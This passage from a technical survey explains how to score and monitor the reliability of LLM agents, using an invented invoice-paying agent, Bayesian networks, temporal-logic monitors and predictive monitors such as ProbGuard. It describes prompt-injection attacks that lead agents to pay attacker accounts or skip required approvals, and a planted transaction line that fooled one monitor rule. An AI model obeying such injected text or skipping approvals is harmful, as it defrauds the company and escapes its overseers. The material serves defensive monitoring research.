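- The approval system has an outage (2%).

The fifth variable is the agent's reliability on this payment, meaning whether it gets the required approval. This depends on the invoice, the model version and the malicious instruction. Without a malicious instruction, the agent skips the approval with these probabilities:

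| | Easy invoice | Hard invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 1% | 3% |
| New model version | 2% | 6% |

With a malicious instruction, the probability is 60% in all four cases.

The last two variables are alerts, one for payments with no approval on record and the other for unusual sequences of tool calls. Both depend on what the agent did and on whether there was an outage. During an outage, approvals reach the log late, and the agent keeps repeating its requests, which looks unusual.

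| Probability of an alert | Approval obtained, no outage | Approval skipped, no outage | Approval obtained, outage | Approval skipped, outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval on record | 5% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Unusual tool calls | 5% | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Without any assumptions, seven yes-or-no variables would require 127 separate probabilities. This network needs at most 20.

Now suppose the agent, running on the new version, pays a hard invoice and both detectors raise an alert. Nobody knows yet whether there was an outage or a malicious instruction. Before the alerts, the probability of a skipped approval is:

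0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.065

The probability of both alerts is an average over the cases with and without an outage:

if the agent skipped the approval: 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.546

if the agent obtained it: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.0139

The likelihood ratio is about 39, which raises the probability of a violation from 6.5% to 73%. The payment's trust score, the probability that it has its approval, falls from 0.93 to 0.27.

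If the scorer had treated the two alerts as independent, the probability of a violation would have been 90%. The network gives a lower figure because an outage could have caused both alerts.

### When something else explains the alerts

Suppose the company's technicians then confirm that the approval system was down. The alert about the missing record no longer counts against the agent, because it would have appeared in 95% of cases whether or not there was a violation. The alert about unusual tool calls still counts slightly, with a ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The probability of a violation drops from 73% to 9.5%. If the technicians had instead ruled out an outage, it would have risen to 94%.

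This effect is called explaining away. When an event has several possible causes, evidence for one makes the others less probable. In this network, outages and violations are independent before the alerts, but become dependent once both alerts have appeared, because either could explain them. The alerts alone raise the probability of an outage from 2% to 24%, which is why the probability of a violation rises only to 73%.

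The same thing happens among the causes of a violation. After both alerts, the probability of a malicious instruction is about 7% for the hard invoice on the new version. For an easy invoice on the old version it would be 15%, because there are fewer innocent explanations for the skipped approval.

If someone finds a malicious instruction in the invoice, the probability of a violation rises to 98%. But a violation caused by a malicious instruction is weak evidence about how the agent handles clean invoices, so the company should lower its score for invoices from outsiders more than its score for payments in general. A counting model would add one bad run whether someone found a malicious instruction or an outage, even though an outage suggests that the violation didn't happen.

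### Which past payments count

Two variables in the network, invoice difficulty and model version, describe the circumstances of the payment and strongly affect the result. For an easy invoice on the old version, the same two alerts would give a 39% probability of a violation instead of 73%.

Context can also change what a signal means. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studies signals from inside a language model, including activity associated with gaming a reward. It estimates the risk of the agent's next action from the signal and the agent's situation, such as the actions available to it, rather than treating a strong signal as a direct probability of failure.

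Trust also depends on the task, as in Marsh's situational trust. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) gives the example of a robot that follows coastlines very well but struggles with roads, so its record on coastlines does little to predict whether it will stay on a road.

Someone must therefore decide which past runs count as evidence about the next one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose the invoice agent has just moved to a new model version and is about to pay a consulting bill. Its record could look like this:

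| Past payments | Number | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 10,000 | 50 | 0.995 |
| Consulting bills | 400 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Consulting bills on the new version | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |

Each of the three scores correctly summarizes some part of the record. The narrowest class resembles the next payment most, but it contains only twelve payments. If the company also matched on supplier and day of the week, the class might contain no payments.

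The scorer can combine rows by using a broad class as the prior and a narrow one as the evidence, just as similar agents' records can provide a starting score. If the prior from the 400 consulting bills counts as 24 runs, the twelve recent payments lower the score from 0.98 to 0.96.

Modellers who use a Bayesian network still have to choose a reference class, and they do so when they decide which variables to include. If they include the model version, for example, they separate runs by version, and if they leave it out, they pool them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) offers some evidence about which variables matter. It found that a single diagram of states and steps fitted the behaviour of four chat models on the same set of tasks, which suggests that tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of steps more than the model does.

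After a model update, the old logs may therefore still show what a normal run looks like, but they may be less useful for estimating violations, because two models can follow the same steps and still differ in how often they ignore a flag. The company also needs to know that an update has happened. *AgentTrace* tries to identify a hidden model from a list of candidates by sending the agent test inputs and examining its tool calls, which could reveal an update that the supplier hasn't announced.

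### Following the network through time

The network above covers only one payment. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph at each step and adds arrows from one step to the next, so the probabilities at each step depend on earlier steps. A hidden Markov model is the simplest kind, with one hidden variable per step.

Suppose an outage has a 90% chance of continuing until the next payment, and outages still affect 2% of payments overall. The agent has just made the payment that raised both alerts, so the probability of an outage is 24%. The next invoice is also hard, and both detectors raise an alert again.

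The two alerts give only a 25% probability of a violation for this payment, whereas they gave 73% for the earlier one. Two pairs of alerts in a row fit an outage much better than two separate violations, and the probability of an outage is now 81%. The new alerts also lower the probability of a violation for the earlier payment to 25%. A system that only adds and subtracts points would have lowered the agent's score twice.

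This calculation allows outages to last from one payment to the next but assumes that the agent's own faults don't. An agent that had permanently stopped asking for approval would also produce one pair of alerts after another. The scorer could add an arrow for lasting faults, but it would then need another signal to distinguish them from outages, such as whether other agents that use the same approval system are also raising alerts. Monitors that check the order of events, which the next section covers, can also feed into such a network.

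### Two early networks, and whose trust they estimate

Wang and Vassileva's *Bayesian Network-Based Trust Model* applies the idea to peer-to-peer file sharing. Each user's software keeps a small Bayesian network for every provider it has downloaded from. The top variable is whether a download was satisfying, and arrows run from it to file type, download speed and file quality. After each download, the software updates the counts used to calculate the network's probability tables.

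For example, suppose 12 of 20 downloads from one provider were satisfying, and that 9 of those 12 and 2 of the 8 unsatisfying ones were music. The provider's overall score is 0.60, but for a user who wants music, Bayes' rule gives 9/11, or 0.82. The software can use the same tables to calculate scores for movies or high-quality music, so it doesn't need to keep a separate score for each.

Wang and Vassileva simulated 40 users and 10 providers over 1,000 interactions and averaged the results of ten runs. Users with networks got slightly more successful recommendations than users with a single general score. Sharing information with other users also helped. When users didn't share, those with networks did worse by the end than those with a single score. Wang and Vassileva suspect that each user had too little experience to fill the network's tables.

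The direction of the arrows may be another weakness. The network assumes that speed and quality are independent given whether a download was satisfying. But the software calculates satisfaction as a weighted sum of the user's satisfaction with speed and with quality, so if a slow download was satisfying, its quality must have been high. The arrows should run from speed and quality to satisfaction, as they do from causes to effects in the invoice network.

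This model estimates how well a provider will serve one user, so it measures trustworthiness, although the estimate depends partly on the user's taste. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, instead estimates how much a human supervisor trusts a robot at each moment. Xu developed it with the roboticist Gregory Dudek.

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network whose hidden variable is the supervisor's trust, from 0 to 1. It divides time into short windows, which last three seconds in Xu's main real-time version. In each window, the expected trust depends on the previous trust and on how well the robot is performing:

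expected trust = previous trust + a constant + w₁ × performance + w₂ × change in performance

The network then compares this forecast with the supervisor's actions, which may include taking over the steering, pressing a button to report a gain or loss of trust, or answering a question about trust after a session. OPTIMo fits the weights separately for each person. For one participant, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064, while the start of a failure lowered it by 0.0118.

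Supervisors sometimes take over only because they want the robot to follow a different path, so the network has a variable for such outside reasons, which can explain away a takeover that would otherwise suggest low trust. For the same participant, if trust had been steady, a takeover without an outside reason pointed to trust below about 0.84. During a change of path, a takeover was almost certain at any level of trust, so it gave no information about trust.

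Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. The model learned from each person's first five sessions and predicted their reported trust during the next five. Its average error was 0.12 with one update per session and 0.16 with an update every three seconds. An older model had an error of 0.32 when it used similar information. Its error fell to 0.14 when Xu fitted it to all the participants together and gave it extra data on the drone's performance.

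These errors are small, but the match between predicted and reported changes in trust was statistically significant for only 7 of the 21 people. Each person gave only five reports in the test sessions, so this is weak evidence either way.

OPTIMo estimates a person's trust in an agent rather than the agent's trustworthiness, so it doesn't measure whether a company's invoice agent follows the rules. The later model in *Trust-based Performance Optimization for Human-Swarm Collaboration* (Zanone and Mohammadpour Velni, 2023) extends a very similar network to teams of robots, but it too estimates the human's trust.

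The same mathematics can estimate the trustworthiness of the person or agent being monitored. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) uses a dynamic Bayesian network to estimate an employee's hidden loyalty from monitoring signals. Its update also accounts for the system's last response to the employee, since a response can change what the monitors later detect. A scorer for the invoice agent would need a similar adjustment if the company restricts the agent after an alert.

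### Networks for language-model agents

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a network for four agents that model insurance risk. One agent prepares the data, another builds a predictive model, a third reviews their work and a fourth explains the results. Each step is a variable with two possible values, success and failure. If the model, the review and the explanation all succeed, the network gives the whole job a 99% chance of success. Otherwise, it gives the job a 1% chance.

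The evidence for each step comes from the probabilities the language model assigned to the words it wrote. Custers and Aslansefat use earlier test runs to convert these into estimates of success, rather than treating them as probabilities of being correct, because a model can assign high probability to a fluent mistake.

The experiments used three small language models, with ten runs each on the original data and twenty on deliberately altered data. The results table labels the network's score "uncertainty", but a higher score means more certainty.

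| Language model | Successful runs, original data | Average score, original data | Average score, altered data | Error detection rate, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 90% |

The model with the highest score detected the fewest errors, and the one with the most successful runs had the lowest score. Altering the data hardly changed the scores, but when Custers and Aslansefat raised the randomness setting from 0.2 to 0.7 for all the agents, the score fell from 87% to 59%. The network seems to measure how predictable the agents' wording is, which has little to do with whether they did the job properly. Combining the signals correctly doesn't help much if they carry little information about the event.

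Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor of uncertainty, not proof that the output is correct. They also note that it ignores repeated revisions. If the reviewer sends work back, only the version it finally accepts counts as evidence, so a step that took three attempts can look the same as one that worked the first time.

Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a more ambitious model in *CENTRY*. It follows a system over time and divides the system's risk among its data, hardware and models. Each of these three sources has a hidden state that changes slowly, while another hidden state tracks the current interaction. The software predicts what the system will do next, measures the prediction error and updates its estimates of the sources of risk.

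Such a split would help a company decide what to repair, but an agent's behaviour alone may not determine the split. An agent that reads an outdated procedure and one that ignores a current procedure can make the same payments. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this and describe the split as a working allocation, without claiming that behaviour can reveal each part's effect. Their method can also learn from records in which someone has established the cause of a problem. For the invoice agent, these records would come from audits.

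### Where the tables come from

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop with 22 experts, says that Bayesian networks make causes explicit and let new evidence refine an estimate. But it also says that large networks need a lot of computation and many entries in their probability tables, and that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers.

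Each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a table, so with ten parents, the table for the agent's reliability would have 1,024 rows. A common shortcut, the noisy-OR model, assumes that each cause can trigger a failure independently of the others, so ten causes need only eleven numbers. But it underestimates the risk when causes reinforce each other. In the invoice network, a hard invoice on the new version leads to a skipped approval 6% of the time, while noisy-OR would give about 4%.

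When there is little data, experts have to estimate the probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends structured methods for questioning several experts and combining their answers into one probability distribution. But the experts may share a bias, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they can give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. For example, experts who have just read about a hijacked agent might estimate the probability of malicious instructions at 5% instead of 1%.

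Audits can correct such guesses, but violations are rare. To estimate a detector's hit rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points, auditors need around 92 known violations. If 2% of payments are violations, the auditors would have to check about 4,600 random payments to find that many. The labels may also be too coarse. *PrefixGuard* (2026) notes that a record often has only one label, for the success or failure of the whole run, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

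A wrong or missing arrow can distort the result more than a wrong number. The invoice network has no arrow from the outage to the agent's reliability, so it assumes that the agent is just as careful when the approval system is down. If the agent instead gives up waiting and pays without approval in half of all outages, the probability of a violation after both alerts and a confirmed outage would be 60%, not 9.5%, because the outage could cause a violation as well as offer an innocent explanation for the alerts. More alerts of the same kind wouldn't show which network is right, but the auditors could find out by checking what the agent did in earlier outages.

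## Temporal logic: rules about order and time

The Bayesian network in the previous section included an alert for payments with no approval on record. No single log entry can trigger this alert, because a $45,000 payment looks the same in the log whether or not Procurement approved it. The payment is a violation only if no approval came before it.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. A banking agent makes the same three calls in two runs, first reading the inbox, then looking up past transactions and finally sending money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an attacker's email.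 The last call alone doesn't show where the account number came from.

Individually harmless steps can also add up to a violation. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to share a summary of customer feedback. It searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it found, and sends the summary and the customers' raw data through an outside email service. A checker that judged each step separately would probably approve them all.

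Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. A program called a monitor can check rules written in this language against a log, entry by entry, while the agent works.

### Four operators and one rule

Four operators are enough for most of the rules in this section:

| Operator | Common symbol | When it holds at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| always A | G | A holds now and at every later step |
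| eventually A | F | A holds now or at some later step |
| next A | X | A holds at the next step |
| once A | ◆ | A holds now or held at some earlier step |

The approval rule for the invoice agent is then, for every invoice x:

always (if the agent pays x and x needs approval, then once Procurement approved x)

Suppose invoices 17 and 18 both need approval. These two logs contain the same four events in different orders:

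| Step | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice 17 arrives | Invoice 17 arrives |
| 2 | Procurement approves 17 | Procurement approves 18 |
| 3 | The agent pays 17 | The agent pays 17 |
| 4 | Procurement approves 18 | Procurement approves 17 |

In the first log, "once Procurement approved 17" becomes true at step 2 and stays true, so the payment at step 3 obeys the rule. In the second log, it becomes true only at step 4, so the payment at step 3 breaks the rule. A scorer that only counted payments and approvals would find no difference between the logs. Both logs would satisfy a looser rule that required only an earlier approval of some invoice.

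"Always A" means the same as "A now, and next always A", so the monitor can check the current entry and carry the rest of the rule forward instead of rereading the log at every step. For the approval rule, it only has to store which invoices Procurement has approved so far.

Some versions of temporal logic also allow time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that lets an agent export data only if someone consented less than 24 hours earlier. In a log they made up to test the rule, an export 12 hours after consent passed and an otherwise identical one 48 hours after consent failed.

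A monitor can only check the rule someone has written. If the company had written its rule in January 2024, when Procurement's threshold was still $50,000, and never updated it, the monitor would have passed the $45,000 payment, just as the agent did.

### What a finite log can settle

The second log proves that the agent broke the approval rule, and nothing the agent does later can change that. The first log doesn't prove that the agent always follows the rule, because its next payment might break it. With an "eventually" rule, a log that shows the payment proves that the agent eventually pays invoice 17, but a log without it can't prove that the agent never will, because the agent might still pay tomorrow.

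Monitors therefore often use three verdicts, which *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) calls true, false and inconclusive. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls the beginning of a log "definitive" if it already settles a question. A few rules never get a definitive answer, such as "always, if someone approves an invoice, the agent eventually pays it". A log can't confirm this rule, because more invoices may come, or refute it, because a late payment may still arrive. With a thirty-day deadline, a log can refute the rule, which is one reason the deadline belongs in the company's second score, for invoices left unpaid.

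A monitor can sometimes confirm an "always" rule if it has information about what the system can do. In one of Bollig's examples, the system can't make an error after a certain event, so the monitor can output "true" as soon as it detects that event. Similarly, if the company permanently removes the invoice agent's authority to pay, a log with no violations up to that day is enough to confirm the rule.

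*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a softer verdict, "presumably true", for a log that hasn't yet broken an "always" rule. This verdict is the same after three clean payments as after three thousand, even though "presumably" sounds like a probability. The beta model from earlier would give these two records different scores, 0.80 and 0.9997.

The two methods work well together because a monitor can give a definite verdict on each payment, which the scorer can count as a good or bad run. "Once Procurement approved x" concerns only the past, so the monitor can check it as soon as the agent pays. But the counting has to happen outside the basic logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that ordinary past-time temporal logic can't express a limit on a rate over a rolling window, such as "fewer than 1% of this month's payments lacked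 approval". That requires an extension that can do arithmetic.

Another way to get a number is to check many rules and report the share that the agent kept. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give each rule a weight and calculate:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

This score runs from 0 to 1 but isn't a probability. If a payment procedure had twenty equally weighted rules and the agent broke only the approval rule, but broke it on every payment, it would score 0.95 even though its probability of avoiding a violation would be zero. Elkoussy and Perez use the score to grade and train agents, and giving some credit for a partly correct run is useful in training. When they tested seven language models on artificial procedures, the models did worst on rules about the overall order of steps.

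### Rules as evidence of an attack

A broken rule can also be evidence about something the log doesn't show directly, such as whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. The rule then works like the fallible detectors in the previous section, and its value as evidence depends on how often the agent breaks it with and without an attack.

Kekatos and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs through a monitor, without running any agents. They wrote five rules, each requiring an agent to get approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing the settings of a device or system.

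A program sorted the agents' tools into these kinds by looking for words in their names. An early version treated any tool with "ack", for "acknowledge", in its name as an approval. That included tools for the chat service Slack, so inviting someone to Slack switched off all the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this and a related error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught from 61.6% to 70.1%.

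The main results come from AgentDojo runs with the language model GPT-4o. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. The likelihood ratio is:

0.701 / 0.293 = 2.4

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 contains a successful attack and the rest are harmless. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999, and an alarm raises them to 2.4 to 999, a probability of 0.24%. In a million runs, the rules would catch about 700 of the 1,000 attacks and raise almost 293,000 false alarms, or more than 400 for each attack caught.

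The alarm is even weaker evidence that someone attacked the agent, successfully or not. The rules fired on only 34.3% of all attacked runs, since an agent that ignores an attack mostly carries on with its normal work. The likelihood ratio is 1.17, so an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to just 0.12%. The 29.3% false alarm rate is also uncertain because there were few harmless runs, so the ratio for successful attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.2.

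Most of the false alarms occurred because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so nobody can approve anything. The condition "once someone approved" is therefore always false, and each rule becomes "the agent never takes this kind of action". In the banking tasks, where moving money is part of the job, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues say that a simple list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The logs also have no timestamps, so the researchers couldn't test rules with time limits on real runs.

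The checking itself seems reliable. On STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks, four monitoring programs all flagged the same 347. But about 29% of the STAC attacks do harm only through the meaning of a text, so rules about the order of actions can't detect them.

Some collections of agent runs do include approvals. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks with the agent throughout the task, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to estimate a likelihood ratio, but it shows that logs can contain the approvals that the rules check for. A company that keeps its invoice approvals in a database should get much better evidence from an approval rule than the AgentDojo figures suggest. In the invented network from the previous section, the alert for a missing approval had a likelihood ratio of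 18 when the approval system was working.

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule that uses information the AgentDojo logs do contain. It flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, the share of harmless runs flagged for moving money fell from 44% to 24%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.9, although there were only 25 harmless runs.

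This rule relies on text that an attacker may be able to write. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that listed the attacker's account in the format of a normal transaction, 94% of the flagged runs passed the check. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if its details came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made, and none of the planted lines worked. Detection and false alarms did not change on the original logs, so a company that tested both versions without an attacker would see no reason to prefer the safer one. The safer version could still fail if an attacker forged a lookup or took control of the account system.

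### Monitors inside a Bayesian network

A scorer can use a Bayesian network to weigh broken rules together instead of treating each one as separate evidence. *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Kulkarni and Schumann, 2025) connects a monitor called R2U2 to a Bayesian network that diagnoses faults in a drone's electric motor system. The monitor turns sensor readings into statements about time, and the network uses these statements as evidence.

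For example, the battery voltage counts as low only if it stays below 21 volts for 30 seconds, so that brief signal dropouts don't look like an empty battery. A dynamic Bayesian network could also account for time, but it would need a copy of the network for every time step it covers. Kulkarni and Schumann estimate that filtering out a longer dip in voltage would take 90 copies, whereas the monitor needs only enough memory for 90 numbers.

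R2U2 can also return "maybe". If the rule is that the drone should reach 300 feet within 20 seconds, the result is "maybe" until the drone gets there or the time runs out. The network takes "maybe" as a third value, so it can use the evidence before the deadline.

The order of events can separate causes that look the same at any one moment. In a simulation, a worn motor bearing made the motor draw more current and then overheat. After the overheating, the network gave high probabilities to both a bad bearing and a bad motor winding. Kulkarni and Schumann added a rule that uses the network's output over time. If only the bearing fault has a high probability for a while, and then both faults do, the rule selects the bearing. It selected the correct fault in this simulation and in a matching one with a bad winding.

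The invoice company could handle late approvals the same way. Its monitor could wait an hour after each payment and report a missing approval only if none had reached the log by then. Outages shorter than an hour would no longer cause false alarms, but the monitor would take an hour to report each real violation.

Kulkarni and Schumann's design also lets the network's output feed back into the network as evidence through the monitor, which risks counting the same evidence twice. A rule such as "the network has suspected the bearing for 20 seconds" adds some information about timing, but most of its information comes from sensor readings that the network has already used. The probability tables would have to allow for this, and the paper doesn't explain how. The tests used only a simulated drone motor, without any AI agent.

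### The probability that a rule will be broken

The rules so far apply to what has already happened, but a company would rather know a violation is likely while it can still prevent it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a predictive monitor as a program that reads the log so far and calculates the probability that a given pattern will appear now or within the next k steps.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses such questions by putting a probability in front of a temporal statement. A company can ask whether "always no violation" has a probability of at least 0.99, or what its probability is. Either way, the company needs a model of what the agent might do next.

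The usual model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. It works like the hidden Markov model from earlier, except that the monitor can see which state the agent is in. Suppose an invoice that needs approval is either waiting normally or waiting while the supplier presses for payment. With invented numbers, the next step is:

| Current state | Procurement approves | The supplier presses for payment | The agent pays without approval |
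|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting normally | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Supplier pressing | 70% | 20% | 10% |

To keep things simple, the agent always pays properly after an approval. Let v be the probability of a violation when the supplier is pressing. The violation can come at the next step, or the supplier can keep pressing and leave the agent in the same position as before:

v = 0.10 + 0.20v

This gives v = 0.125. For an invoice that is waiting normally, the probability of a violation is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.125, or about 0.021. The probability of staying safe is 0.979 at first and drops to 0.875 once the supplier starts pressing. If the company sets its alarm to go off below 0.9, it goes off at that point, before the agent has broken any rule.

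This number fits the standard form for a trust score. The event is a payment without approval, the context is the current state, and the horizon is the rest of the run.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind, and a 2026 revision describes its latest tests. An expert first chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household agent, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so the monitor ignores everything else about the situation.

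ProbGuard then learns the Markov chain by counting moves between states in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next on 31 of those occasions, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one imaginary observation to every physically possible move, so that moves missing from the recorded runs don't get a probability of zero.

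While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's instructions so that it can change its plan.

The household tests used an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to an alarm | Alarm threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
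| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. This was clearly better than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3, which completed about as many tasks but had twice as many unsafe runs. Even with warnings, at least 38% of runs were safe but incomplete, so preventing a violation often did not result in a completed task.

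Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation beforehand in all seven test scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms in a separate set of safe drives. Three warnings came less than a second ahead, which may be too late to help.

The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, needed a threshold of 0.7. At that setting, ProbGuard raised an alarm in every safe scenario, and at 0.5 it did so in 75% of them. An alarm that goes off on every drive will always give plenty of warning, so the 38.66 seconds is weak evidence that ProbGuard can predict danger.

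### Were the probabilities right?

Wang and Wei call ProbGuard's probabilities "well-calibrated". In their left-turn example, the model gives a slow car a 47% risk of collision if nothing ahead has priority and 57% if another vehicle does. The higher risk in the second case makes sense, but they don't report how often cars in these two states actually crashed, so readers can't tell whether either figure is accurate. The false alarms don't show this either, because the researchers chose how many safe and dangerous scenarios to include.

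One reason to doubt the exact numbers is that each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. By the paper's calculation, getting within 0.1 of the chain's true probability with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for household tasks. In one example, ProbGuard warns the agent because its probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9. An error of 0.1 would be enough to reverse that decision.

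The second is the assumption that only the current state matters. Two agents may both be in the kitchen with the stove on, but one has just accepted an urgent job elsewhere in the house. If the facts chosen to describe the state don't include the new job, both agents get the same probability. More data wouldn't fix this, and Wang and Wei list it as a main threat to their results.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) reports the average gap between monitors' stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For one monitor, the gap was 0.058 when its output was treated as the probability that the assumption it watched held, but 0.315 when the same output was treated as the probability that the whole system would stay safe. A monitor that is well calibrated for one event may therefore be poorly calibrated for another.

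### What a Markov chain adds

Dhodapkar and Pishori used a simpler chain, with five risk levels from safe to violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They estimated the chain from 285 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet and tested it on 72 others. Their monitor caught 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the runs with violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones.

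The likelihood ratio of 8 is well above the 2.4 for the five rules, but the monitor also had access to the type of task, and violation rates differed greatly between types. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the agents' behaviour, would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe runs. The chain may still help with timing, but these results don't show that it predicts violations any better than the type of task does.

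A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. A model that used the last three levels predicted the next one correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the simple chain. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simple chain because it was faster and because adding one earlier level didn't change the number of violations caught.

They also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows because their chain has no state for finishing a task safely. An agent in the model keeps taking steps forever, so even a small risk per step adds up to certainty. In the actual runs, only 3% of the debugging tasks ended in a violation. The invoice example avoids this problem because a properly approved payment ends the run.

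Evidence on all such monitors is still thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of rules and monitors for language-model agents and cites ProbGuard's 65.37% as a sign that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety. But it gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

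### Rules about uncertain beliefs

Ordinary temporal logic treats each fact in the log as true or false. That works for approvals in a database, but a robot may be unsure whether there is an obstacle ahead. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) replaces these facts with the subjective logic opinions described earlier, which are split into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A rule such as "always safe" then applies to a series of opinions.

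To evaluate the rule, the monitor must combine opinions from different times. Subjective logic has several ways to do this, called fusion operators, and Herd and colleagues let the user pick one. The user's choice matters a great deal. Suppose auditors check three batches of the invoice agent's payments. The first two batches have 20 approved payments each, and the third has 3 approved payments and 7 violations. The company wants its belief that the agent follows the approval rule to stay at 0.8 or higher.

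Cumulative fusion adds up the counts, giving 43 good payments and 7 bad ones. Belief is 43/52, or 0.83, so the agent passes. Averaging fusion averages the old counts with the new ones each time a batch arrives. After the third batch, the counts are 11.5 good and 3.5 bad, belief is 11.5/17, or 0.68, and the agent fails. Averaging one batch at a time gives the latest batch half the weight, much like a forgetting factor of 0.5. It therefore mainly tests whether the claim still holds, whereas cumulative fusion tests whether the whole record supports it.

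Herd and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a made-up series of 80 opinions about whether a situation was safe. Confidence started high, dropped suddenly and then recovered. "Always safe" held throughout under cumulative fusion, but the drop was enough to refute it under consensus and compromise fusion. They acknowledge that the choice of fusion operator changes what the rule tests, and they recommend no default.

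The word "always" is misleading for some of these questions. In ordinary temporal logic, one violation permanently refutes an "always" rule, but under cumulative fusion the invoice agent passes with seven violations. That tolerance is sensible if a camera sometimes misreads a scene, but it only hides the violation if the auditors know that a payment lacked approval.

The test for deciding that a rule has failed also matters. In one example, Herd and colleagues count "always safe" as refuted whenever belief is below 0.8. Belief starts at 0 for a new agent because there is no evidence yet, so the agent would fail before doing anything. They chose this test to make the graphs easier to read, and they also describe one that requires strong disbelief. All their examples use synthetic data, so nobody yet knows which settings work for a real agent.

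### Trust as part of the logic

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) presents PRTL\*, which adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and trust to a probabilistic temporal logic. Rules can therefore include statements about trust itself.

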